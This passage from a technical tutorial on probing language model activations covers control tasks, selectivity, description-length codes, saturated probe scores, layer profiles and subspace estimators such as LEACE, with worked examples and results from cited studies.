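| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from a greater ability to memorise. The rank limit restricted the linear probe to at most ten directions and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the random ones, so ten dimensions were enough for nearly all of its accuracy on 45 parts of speech.

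The control also reversed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer helps the probe because it is closer to the embeddings, which makes words easier to identify. If so, ranking layers by accuracy partly ranks them by how easily words can be identified from them.

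For true and false statements about cities, an equivalent control would give each city a random label. This control is informative only if the same cities appear in both the training and test sets. If all statements about a city are in the same set, the training data contain no information about the test cities' labels, and the probe's expected accuracy is at chance.

Later papers use "control task" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as assigning random labels to inputs, which would also cover simply shuffling the labels. But shuffling breaks the link between a word and its label, so accuracy falls to about chance however well the probe can memorise words. Subtracting the same chance score from every layer's accuracy doesn't change how the layers rank.

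Low selectivity can come from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model and reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. Judged by selectivity, it was the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. If the activations make words easy to identify, the representation also contributes to the control score.

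Comparing the model with an untrained copy shows how much training added. Random layers scramble their input but don't necessarily destroy information, and an invertible linear map leaves separability unchanged. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe reached 96.3%, almost as high as on ELMo's trained second layer. But the probe's selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, against 31.4 on the trained layer, so it seems to have relied more on word identity. When the answer has to be computed, the untrained score can be close to chance. In *Inside the Loop*, where the model had to follow a chain of steps through a permutation, the untrained score stayed within 0.008 of chance. Trained embeddings can raise the untrained score, so a study should state whether it randomised them too.

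### Description-length probing

Two layers can give the same final accuracy even if one needs far more training examples to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference in bits. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. Sending a label with K possible values takes log₂ K bits without a probe. With a probe that gives the correct label probability p, it takes −log₂ p bits, which is small when p is close to 1.

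The receiver needs the probe as well. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, tₛ, the total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summing over i from 1 to s − 1,

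where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 true/false labels. The first 100 take one bit each to encode, and a probe trained on them assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct value of every later label. Each of the remaining 900 then takes 0.074 bits, so the total is about 167 bits. If the probe at another layer needs 400 examples to become that good, and each of those takes a full bit, the total is about 444 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second layer's code is more than twice as long.

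Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Changing the random seed changed the ranking of the two upper layers by accuracy but not by code length. A second version of the method, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and counts their bits, gave similar results. In a separate experiment, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% with random weights above the embeddings, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

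A code can still be short just because the probe quickly learns a superficial cue, such as a word like "aim" that appears in most of the ambitious texts. Code length also grows with the number of labels, so it is only useful for comparing layers or models on the same dataset.

### When almost every concept scores near 1

A probe can pass these controls and still give a score that is useless for comparisons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) followed Python constructs such as the "for" loop through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 24 layers and a width of 2,240. For each construct, a program generated 1,440 prompts that used it normally and 1,440 that contained the same token in another role, such as in a comment, string or variable name. It chose names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.

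Each construct's prompts came from eight basic code shapes, and the cross-validation held out whole shapes. Each probe read the residual stream at one layer, on the construct's first token. Wilam tested 164 constructs in this way at four stages of training:

| | Untrained | 4.19 billion tokens | 83.9 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probe accuracy | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
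| Median margin | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| Size of the neurons' response to "for" | 15.7 | 184.5 | 143.0 | 96.0 |

By Cover's theorem, a probe at this width could separate almost any labelling of 2,880 prompts in general position, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts would not have distinguished a real result from an effect of dimension. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 on held-out prompts, so the high scores are not an effect of dimension. The untrained baseline shows that most of the separability came from training.

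But most of the scores are too close to the maximum to compare. No construct reached 0.99 in the untrained model. At each trained checkpoint, 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs did, and the lowest score was 0.902. The median AUC was 1.000. A difference of 0.001 in accuracy corresponds to at most three prompts. Wilam concludes that such scores cannot be used to rank constructs, layers or checkpoints.

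Some of the accuracy may come from the surrounding code. For eight compound statements, the generator did not match the code around the two uses. For instance, every prompt with "while" in another role contained a comparison, but only 69% of the prompts with a real "while" loop did. But trained-model probes also separated two grammatical roles of the same token almost perfectly. Probes that distinguished "for" in a loop from "for" in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) scored 0.68–0.75 in the untrained model and had a median of 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint on.

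Wilam proposes measuring individual neurons instead. The "profile" of a construct is a difference of means, taken for each MLP neuron between its activations in the two sets of prompts and divided by that neuron's usual spread. The loop and the comprehension shared about a quarter of the neurons in the top 5% of their profiles, compared with 5% by chance and 87% for two independent draws of loop prompts. The profile therefore distinguishes constructs that the probes score equally, but it measures which neurons respond, not how separable the classes are. The trend over training also depends on the units, since the size of the response fell for 148 of 169 constructs in raw units but rose for 144 of them in standardised units.

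The study covers one model and one programming language, but the same thing can happen in English. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed OLMo-2 1B for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy over the 16 layers reached about 95% by training step 4,000 and hardly changed from then until step 36,000.

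### Replacing a saturated score

**Margin.** The signed distance of an example from the probe's hyperplane is

m = y(w·h + b)/‖w‖,

where y is +1 or −1 according to the class. Distances can keep growing after every example is on the correct side. In Wilam's study, the median margin rose until 83.9 billion tokens and then fell, while accuracy stayed the same. But that margin is in the probe's own units, so a comparison is fair only if every probe uses the same scaling and penalty.

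Reblitz-Richardson instead adds Gaussian noise to the test activations and records how much noise it takes to push accuracy below 60%. This amount is closely related to the margin, because noise with standard deviation σ in every entry also moves an example along w with standard deviation σ. An example at distance m from the hyperplane therefore crosses it with probability Φ(−m/σ).

Both measures depend on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation doubles the distances without making the classes easier to tell apart. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activations grew about eightfold from early to late layers, and late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer, the ratio was only about two. Rescaling also removed most of the change over training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mean noise tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7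 in raw units, but rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 after rescaling.

A simple alternative is to compute d′ directly from the held-out scores instead of converting it from AUC. Rescaling the activations does not change this d′, and it can keep rising after AUC reaches 1. However, d′ corresponds to a specific error rate only if the scores are roughly Gaussian, and a few extreme scores can distort it.

Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 harder pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. Accuracy on these levelled off near 77%, well below the ceiling. In the fully trained model, a probe trained on three of the four types of pair reached 84.8% on the fourth, compared with 59.8% for a classifier based on word counts, so the probe was using more than particular words.

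A harder contrast tests a different concept, however, so its score cannot simply replace the old one. It may also saturate, as the contrast between the two roles of "for" did. The plateau at 77% may reflect a limit on what a model of this size represents, or on what a linear probe can read from activations averaged over a sentence.

Training the probe on fewer examples lowers its score, which can make differences visible again. Hewitt and Liang cut the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity while keeping accuracy high, since the random tags needed more examples than the real ones. For predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, it also considerably reduced accuracy on the real task. The right number of labels therefore varies with the concept. The result also depends on which examples are sampled, so the experimenter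 should average over many draws. Uninformative dimensions also lower accuracy when labels are scarce, so a layer can score worse just because its activations vary in more ways unrelated to the concept.

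## Comparing separability across layers

A layer profile plots a concept's separability against layer number. It requires one probe per layer, and its shape is informative only if the probes are comparable.

### Building a layer profile

Almost everything except the layer should stay the same: the examples, the token whose activation the probe reads, the type of probe, and the split into training and test groups. A new random split at every layer would add noise to the curve, and some of that noise would look like peaks. The experimenter should, however, refit the standardisation and the penalty at each layer, because the scale of activations varies.

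These differences in scale make raw probe scores a poor way to compare layers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that the mean projection of a 28-layer model's activations onto a trait direction rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 27. Divided by the activations' average length, the projection was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14, and 0.42 at layers 16 and 24, so the later growth came mostly from longer activations. AUC avoids this problem because multiplying all of a layer's scores by the same positive number doesn't change it.

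Error bars on a profile should support comparisons between layers. The difference in AUC between two nearby layers can be much more certain than either AUC, because their probes tend to make errors on the same hard examples. With 100 test examples per class, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.82 at layer 14 and 0.80 at layer 18 look indistinguishable if each has its own error bar, even when the difference is reliable. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference, the experimenter repeatedly resamples the test groups and records the difference between the two layers' AUCs on each resample.

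Using test results to pick the best layer, then reporting its AUC from those same results, also overstates separability. Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true AUC of 0.80, each measured with a standard error of 0.03. The highest measured AUC would average 0.86 if the errors were independent, and 0.83 if they had a correlation of 0.75.

Nested cross-validation prevents this by choosing the layer using only the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses this method on 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. It divides the prompts into eight groups and holds out each group in turn for testing. To choose a layer, it trains a difference-of-means classifier at every layer on six of the remaining seven groups and scores it on the seventh, repeating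 this until each of the seven has been scored. It then trains a logistic regression probe on all seven groups at the layer with the best average score, and tests that probe on the held-out group.

The winning layer varied from fold to fold:

| Base model | Layers chosen in the eight folds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17 to 19 in seven folds, 27 in one | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 to 23 | 17 |
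| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 to 45 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 in six folds, 29 and 47 in the others | 43 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing one group of training prompts could move the best layer by a third of the model's depth, so it would be far too precise to say that this model represents harmfulness "at layer 17". The nested AUC is still valid, but it measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than that of any one layer.

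The eight fold scores also give error bars that are too narrow. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a mean treats the scores as independent, but any two folds share six of their seven training groups. One dataset isn't enough to estimate the size of the error. The study therefore relied more on agreement between four model families and on a second set of 2,474 prompts, which it scored at the fixed median layers. These prompts weren't used to choose the layers, so they provide a fair test of them.

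Some studies count the embeddings as layer 0 and others start with the output of the first layer, so "layer 12" can refer to different activations. To compare layers across models, researchers usually divide the layer number by the total number of layers.

### The steady rise in image networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes throughout networks that classify images. In ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a probe on the pixels had an error rate of 0.99. The error fell to 0.94 after the first of 16 blocks of layers and to 0.31 after the last. It rose only once between them, from 0.76 to 0.77.

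This is consistent with information theory. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it cannot add information about what the photograph shows. It can, however, increase the amount of information that a hyperplane can use, which is what a linear probe measures, even while discarding other information. In a language model, the information at a single token can also increase, because attention copies it from other tokens. A rising profile at the last token can therefore mean that the token has gained information, that a hyperplane can use more of the information already there, or both.

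There are two reasons not to expect the same steady rise in language models. The first is that a transformer has the same width at every layer, whereas the probes in ResNet-50 received more dimensions at later layers, which makes separation easier. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The extra dimensions cannot explain the whole trend, since the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 over six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

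The more important reason is that the probes predicted the same classes the network was trained to predict. ResNet-50 ends in a linear classifier, so training directly rewards linear separability of those classes at the last layer. Training a language model rewards making the next token easy to predict from the last layer, but it doesn't directly reward making truth or toxicity easier to separate there than in the middle layers.

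### Concept depth

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) drew layer profiles for nine language models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families. For each of nine datasets with yes/no labels, covering facts, emotions and reasoning, they trained one logistic regression per layer on 80% of the data. They proposed that simple concepts become separable in early layers and complex ones in later layers, and called this "concept depth".

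Several profiles fit the idea that harder concepts become separable in later layers. Accuracy on true and false statements about cities climbed steeply in the lower layers and then stayed nearly perfect, while on Counterfact, a more varied set of factual statements, it rose later and less far. Both datasets are about truth, so their profiles differ because the statements differ, and a profile therefore describes a concept on a particular dataset. On two reasoning datasets, StrategyQA and Coinflip, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, which does not fit the idea.

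The argument is also partly circular, because Jin and colleagues classified a dataset as complex partly by whether probes needed deep layers to do well on it. They also measured difficulty independently, by how often LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, which ranged from 51% on Coinflip to 94% on film reviews.

Showing the whole accuracy curve is safer than relying on their two summary numbers, the "jumping point" and the "converging point". The jumping point is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. If accuracy climbs from 50% to 93% in eight steps, each multiplying it by 1.08, there is no jumping point. They define the converging point as the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. If accuracy levels off at layer 10 and stays flat, the converging point is therefore the final layer, not layer 10.

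### Flat and falling profiles

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared two properties of the same words in 16 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. One was the lemma, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". The other was the inflection, such as past tense or plural. Their 54,816 examples came from 8,415 English sentences and covered 7,848 lemmas and 8 types of inflection. At every layer they trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units:

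| | Lemma | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, early layers | 0.8–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Linear probe, last layers | Lower in every model, down to 0.3 in one | 0.9–1.0 |
| MLP probe | Higher, and falls less with depth | About the same as the linear probe |
| Selectivity | Near 0 | 0.4–0.6 |

Neither profile rises. On lemmas, the MLP loses less accuracy than the linear probe, so part of the fall comes from information that is still there but no longer in linear form. But selectivity is near zero, which means the probes learn random labels for words about as well as they learn lemmas. The falling curve therefore mostly reflects that individual words become harder to identify with depth, as Hewitt and Liang suspected in ELMo.

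Li and Subramani also measured the overall dimensionality of the activations at each depth. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for, and counted how many it takes to reach a given share:

| Model (width) | Share of variance | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1,600) | 50% | 113 | 1 | 118 |
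| | 90% | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B (4,096) | 50% | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| | 90% | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) | 50% | 373 | 240 | 35 |
| | 90% | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

They conclude that dimensionality generally declines with depth, though in some models it is lowest in the middle layers. The trend depends on the threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of dimensions falls steadily at the 50% threshold but rises before it falls at the 90% threshold.

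Linear probes separate inflection about equally well at Pythia's first layer, where it takes 391 dimensions to explain half the variance, and at its middle layer, where it takes one. These results give little reason to believe their interpretation that the middle layers of models like Pythia compress the activations into a tight subspace that encodes inflection cleanly. A linear probe can give large weights to directions that hardly vary, so it may be reading inflection from dimensions that explain only the last few per cent of the variance. The dominant component could come from a few very large values unrelated to inflection. In any case, the overall dimensionality of the activations is a different quantity from the size of a concept's subspace.

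### When four concepts emerge

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tracked toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning across the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For reasoning, they compared questions that require combining several facts with questions that require recalling one. They defined a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most in a single step. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. Gemma's reasoning scores dropped below their starting value between layers 6 and 14, then recovered at layer 15.

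Separability does not necessarily rise at a belief point. The average score grows when activations get longer, as in the 28-layer model above, and if the negative examples' scores rise equally, the classes are no easier to tell apart. For toxicity, Palit and colleagues found that two features computed in Gemma's first layer, which respond to slurs, expletives and insults to people's intelligence, carried most of the signal for predicting the probe's score. Much of what the probe uses is therefore available 21 layers before the belief point. The dip in reasoning scores likewise may not reflect a drop in separability, and an AUC profile would show whether it does.

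Their study used the average probe accuracy of all the concepts at a given layer as a baseline for predicting each concept's accuracy at that layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.08. This figure is rough because it comes from only four concepts, but it suggests that no single layer is a good default for all of them.

The best layer can also change with the test. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how hard a problem is. Probes on shallow layers worked best for other languages, while probes on deeper layers worked best for the language they were trained on. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on stories with ordinary words and tested it on another dataset with invented words. The probe was near chance up to layer 16 but reached 0.844 and 0.913 on the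 two parts of the new dataset at layer 24. Someone who wants a probe to work on new kinds of text should therefore compare layers on such text, keeping some of it back to test the chosen layer. The best layer for reading a concept may also differ from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that a probe for Gemma-3-27B's preferences between tasks generalised best at layer 32, but adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's choices most at layer 23.

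### Profiles with several peaks

A profile can also rise and fall more than once. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studied such profiles with three quantities that need no trained probe. (The second version of the paper, which the figures here come from, withdraws several claims of the first.) Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the class means at layer l, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ the covariance matrices within each class. **Separation** is

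S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)),

where tr, the trace, adds up the variances of all the entries of the activation. **Coherence** is

C(l) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components of both classes pooled together, largest first. **Velocity** is the change in separation from one layer to the next after smoothing:

v(l) = S̃(l) − S̃(l − 1),

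where S̃(l) is the average of S over layers l − 1, l and l + 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving v(l) = (S(l + 1) − S(l − 2))/3.

Separation looks like d′, but it divides by the spread in every direction instead of only the spread along the probe. Suppose that at two layers the class means are 1 apart, and that examples vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction they occupy. At the first layer they vary in 4 directions and at the second in 100:

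| | Varies in 4 directions | Varies in 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance within a class | 1 | 25 |
| Separation S | 1 | 0.2 |
| d′ along the difference of means | 2 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Separation falls by a factor of five, although a well-estimated probe does equally well at both layers. A peak in S can therefore mean either that the classes have moved apart or that the activations vary less in unrelated directions. Henry acknowledges that S does not always rise and fall with linear separability, and that a few dimensions often dominate the total variance.

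Coherence has a similar weakness. It is the share of variance along the first principal component, whether or not that component is related to the concept. On the words that Li and Subramani studied, coherence would be at least 0.9 in the middle layer of Pythia 6.9B for any concept.

Henry computed profiles for 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and for seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Each concept had 250 pairs of texts, and the activations came from the last token. A program found the peaks of S and divided the layers into zones at the low points between them, which gave an average of 2.20 zones per concept and model. In OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the separation for causation peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, causation had a single zone that spanned the whole network.

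The average depends on what counts as a peak. The program accepted any peak that rose above its surroundings by at least 0.5% of the profile's maximum, and merged neighbours if the valley between them was shallower than 3%. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the first threshold from 10% to 0.5% raised the total from 7 zones to 10 across the seven concepts. With 250 pairs, bumps this small could easily be sampling noise, and a follow-up study compared the faintest zones with permuted data in only 5 of its 28 models. The large double peaks are more convincing. However, all the texts for these profiles came from one language model, so the peaks may partly reflect how that model writes about each concept.

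Concepts also do not peak in a consistent order across models. The typical rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05 over 29 models, although Henry had predicted a consistent order. The correlation rose to 0.43 when Henry took each concept's depth from its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone. The follow-up study, with 17 concepts, found 0.40. A profile from one model is therefore at best a rough guide to another model's profile.

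### The direction rotates with depth

Two layers can have equally good probes that point in different directions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the difference of means at the first and last layers of each zone, using 29 models and 17 concepts. The average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Noise in the estimates would keep the cosine below 1 even if the direction did not change. When Henry split the examples in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, the cosine averaged 0.970 across seven models.

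That comparison somewhat exaggerates the rotation. Henry measured the 0.970 at the layer where separation peaks and noise matters least, while the first layer of a zone gives a noisier estimate. The cosine also depends on the length of the zones, since more rotation can occur over a longer zone. But noise is unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

Rotation does not require the model to erase the earlier direction. Layers add to the residual stream, so the difference of means at the end of a zone is

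δ_end = δ_start + ε,

where ε is the difference between what the layers in between added to the two classes on average. If ε is at right angles to δ_start, the cosine between the two differences is ‖δ_start‖/‖δ_end‖. A cosine of 0.285 then means that the final difference is 3.5 times as long as the first one, with the first still fully present inside it.

A probe from the start of the zone may nevertheless fail at the end, because activations have also grown and vary more along the probe's direction. If the within-class spread at the last layer were equal in all directions, using the old direction would multiply d′ by the cosine between the old and new directions. A probe's d′ would then drop from 4 to 1.14, for example, and its AUC from 0.998 to 0.79. Its accuracy could drop further, even to chance, because the old layer's threshold may put every example from the new layer on the same side.

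The angle between the old and new directions does not by itself determine how much a probe loses when it is transferred, so the only reliable test is to apply the old probe to the new activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* studied probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts, and transferred them between models at the same layer instead of between layers. Further training of a base model rotated the difference-of-means direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the base model's probe changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, the rotation alone should have left the probe with 82 to 86% of the separation between the classes, but the probe kept 88 to 98%.

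Henry tested whether it is better to wait until a concept's direction stops rotating before fitting a probe, by removing the direction from the activations and measuring how much separation remained at the final layer. Removing it just after the end of each zone worked better than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. But compared with other layers at a similar depth, the layers after each zone did better in only 263 of 493 cases, which is close to chance. The advantage therefore came from removing the direction later, perhaps because the model had fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept.

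### How a layer can create separability

An MLP can make a concept linearly separable by computing a product, as in the exclusive-or example. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes how layer normalisation can also make a concept linearly separable, in a one-layer transformer simple enough to analyse by hand.

The model reads sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In some training sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore helps to predict the last token.

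After the first two tokens, x and y, attention adds half of the following vector to the activation:

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(subject of y) + β₁u(attribute of x) − β₂u(y).

Here e(·) is a token's embedding, u(·) is the direction that raises a token's probability as the next word, and the four coefficients are positive. If x is France and y is Paris, the subject of y is x and the attribute of x is y, so the terms cancel in pairs. If x is France and y is Rome, the four terms involve four different vectors and nothing cancels, so false pairs produce longer activation vectors.

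No hyperplane can separate the activations by this difference in length. The contributions of x and y add, so the activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe would have to give the first two positive scores and the last two negative scores, which is impossible for the same reason as with exclusive-or.

Layer normalisation then divides each activation by its length. Suppose all four coefficients are 2. For a true pair, the activation is the sum of the embedding of y and a fixed vector that marks the position. These two vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, so the activation has length √2. A false pair adds four more perpendicular vectors of length 1, which makes the length √6. After the division, the component along the position vector is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 for every false one.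 The difference in length has become a difference along one direction, so a threshold of 0.56 on this component separates the true pairs from the false ones perfectly.

Small trained transformers behaved similarly. With 512 subjects and 512 attributes, a one-layer model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Probes trained on activations from before the normalisation step did no better than always guessing the more common class, but probes trained on activations from after it succeeded. A layer profile of this model would depend on whether the experimenter read the activations before or after that step.

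The check on a full-sized model used saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. Each input consisted of four factual statements, with either true or false ones leading up to the last. The experimenters recorded how often the model completed a statement correctly and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
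|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The results support part of the account. The model became less certain of its next word after false statements than after true ones, and this gap kept widening after memorisation had slowed. But the AUC climbed alongside memorisation from early in training, with no sudden second phase. The AUCs are imprecise. An untrained model should score about 0.5, so the 0.383 at step 0 suggests considerable noise or a leak between matched inputs with opposite labels.

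The check found no sign that layer normalisation itself makes truth separable in Pythia-6.9B. A linear probe detected truth increasingly well over many layers, with no jump at a normalisation step. Normalisation can create linear separability, as it does in the small model, but the gradual improvement in Pythia probably also depends on other parts of the network, such as the MLPs that the small model lacks.

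## Finding the subspace that carries a concept

A probe for a yes/no concept has one weight vector, but a concept such as profession, with dozens of values, can take up many dimensions. Several methods estimate a concept's subspace from labelled activations. Their estimates often differ because some methods look for directions that a probe can use to predict the concept, while others look for directions along which the class means differ.

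### Why C classes give at most C − 1 dimensions

Suppose that a concept has C values, and that class c has mean activation μ_c and makes up a share p_c of the examples. The overall mean is then μ = Σ p_c μ_c. Centring subtracts μ from every class mean, and the results satisfy

Σ p_c(μ_c − μ) = μ − μ = 0.

Each centred mean is therefore a weighted sum of the others, and together they span at most C − 1 dimensions. With two classes, both centred means lie along the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. Without centring, the means can span C dimensions, but the extra dimension only reflects how far all the activations lie from the origin.

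The means can also span fewer than C − 1 dimensions. The means of seven weekdays arranged in a heptagon span only two. In the exclusive-or example, both classes have the mean (½, ½), so the centred means span zero dimensions, even though a nonlinear classifier could separate the classes perfectly.

### The estimators

| Estimator | Directions that span the subspace | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
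| Classifier weights | One weight vector per class | Probability of the correct labels |
| Discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ) | Variance between classes relative to variance within them |
| Principal components of class means | Leading components of the μ_c | Variance among the class means |
| Feature-label covariance | p_c(μ_c − μ) | Covariance with the labels |
| LEACE | The same span, with a different projection | Smallest edit that makes the class means equal |
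| Partial least squares | A sequence of directions, found one at a time | Covariance with the part of the label not yet predicted |

**Classifier weights** come from multinomial logistic regression, which gives each class a weight vector w_c and makes its probability proportional to exp(w_c·h + b_c). Adding the same vector to every w_c leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between weight vectors matter, and these also span at most C − 1 dimensions.

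**Discriminant analysis** extends the earlier LDA probe to several classes by multiplying each centred mean by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ. If Σ has no inverse, adding εI makes it invertible. But Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that as ε shrinks to zero, the resulting direction approaches the part of the difference of means that lies outside all the within-class variation in the sample, rather than the true discriminant. New examples may well vary in that direction.

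**Principal components of class means** are directions ordered by how much the means vary along them, so an experimenter can keep only the first few. Keeping all of them, after centring, gives the same subspace as the **feature-label covariance**. The covariance method represents the label by C indicator variables, where z_c is 1 for examples in class c and 0 for the rest. The covariance of the activation with z_c is p_c(μ_c − μ), a multiple of the centred mean.

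**LEACE** (least-squares concept erasure) is a method for removing a concept from activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear predictor trained with a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, cannot improve on a constant guess exactly when all the class means are equal. Part of the proof is short. The average of a linear score over a class depends only on the class mean, and with a convex loss, variation around that average can only increase the expected loss. LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, by mean squared distance:

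1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the activations. Whitening multiplies them by W, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
2. Project each whitened activation at right angles onto the span of the whitened class means.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening. This gives the activation's concept part, and subtracting it from the original activation erases the concept.

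When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from the 2018 language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method removed 360.

For a yes/no concept, let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and let w = Σ⁻¹δ be the discriminant weights. The three steps then reduce to

concept part of h = [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ.

LEACE uses the discriminant weights to measure how much to remove, and removes it along the difference of means. The earlier two-dimensional example, with correlation 0.8 and δ = (1, 0), shows why this helps. Here "inside" means the part of the activation that the method assigns to the concept, and "outside" means what is left:

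| Method | AUC inside | AUC outside |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant weights (1, −0.8), projecting at right angles | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Difference of means (1, 0), projecting at right angles | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Removing the direction of the weights leaves the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1), along which the class means still differ. If we remove the difference of means instead, only the second coordinate remains, and its mean is the same in both classes. But the first coordinate alone predicts the class less accurately than the discriminant score does. LEACE achieves the better figure in each column. It also changes the data less than removing the difference of means does, because it replaces the first coordinate with a prediction from the second instead of with a constant. With equally common classes, the mean squared change is 0.61 instead of 1.25.

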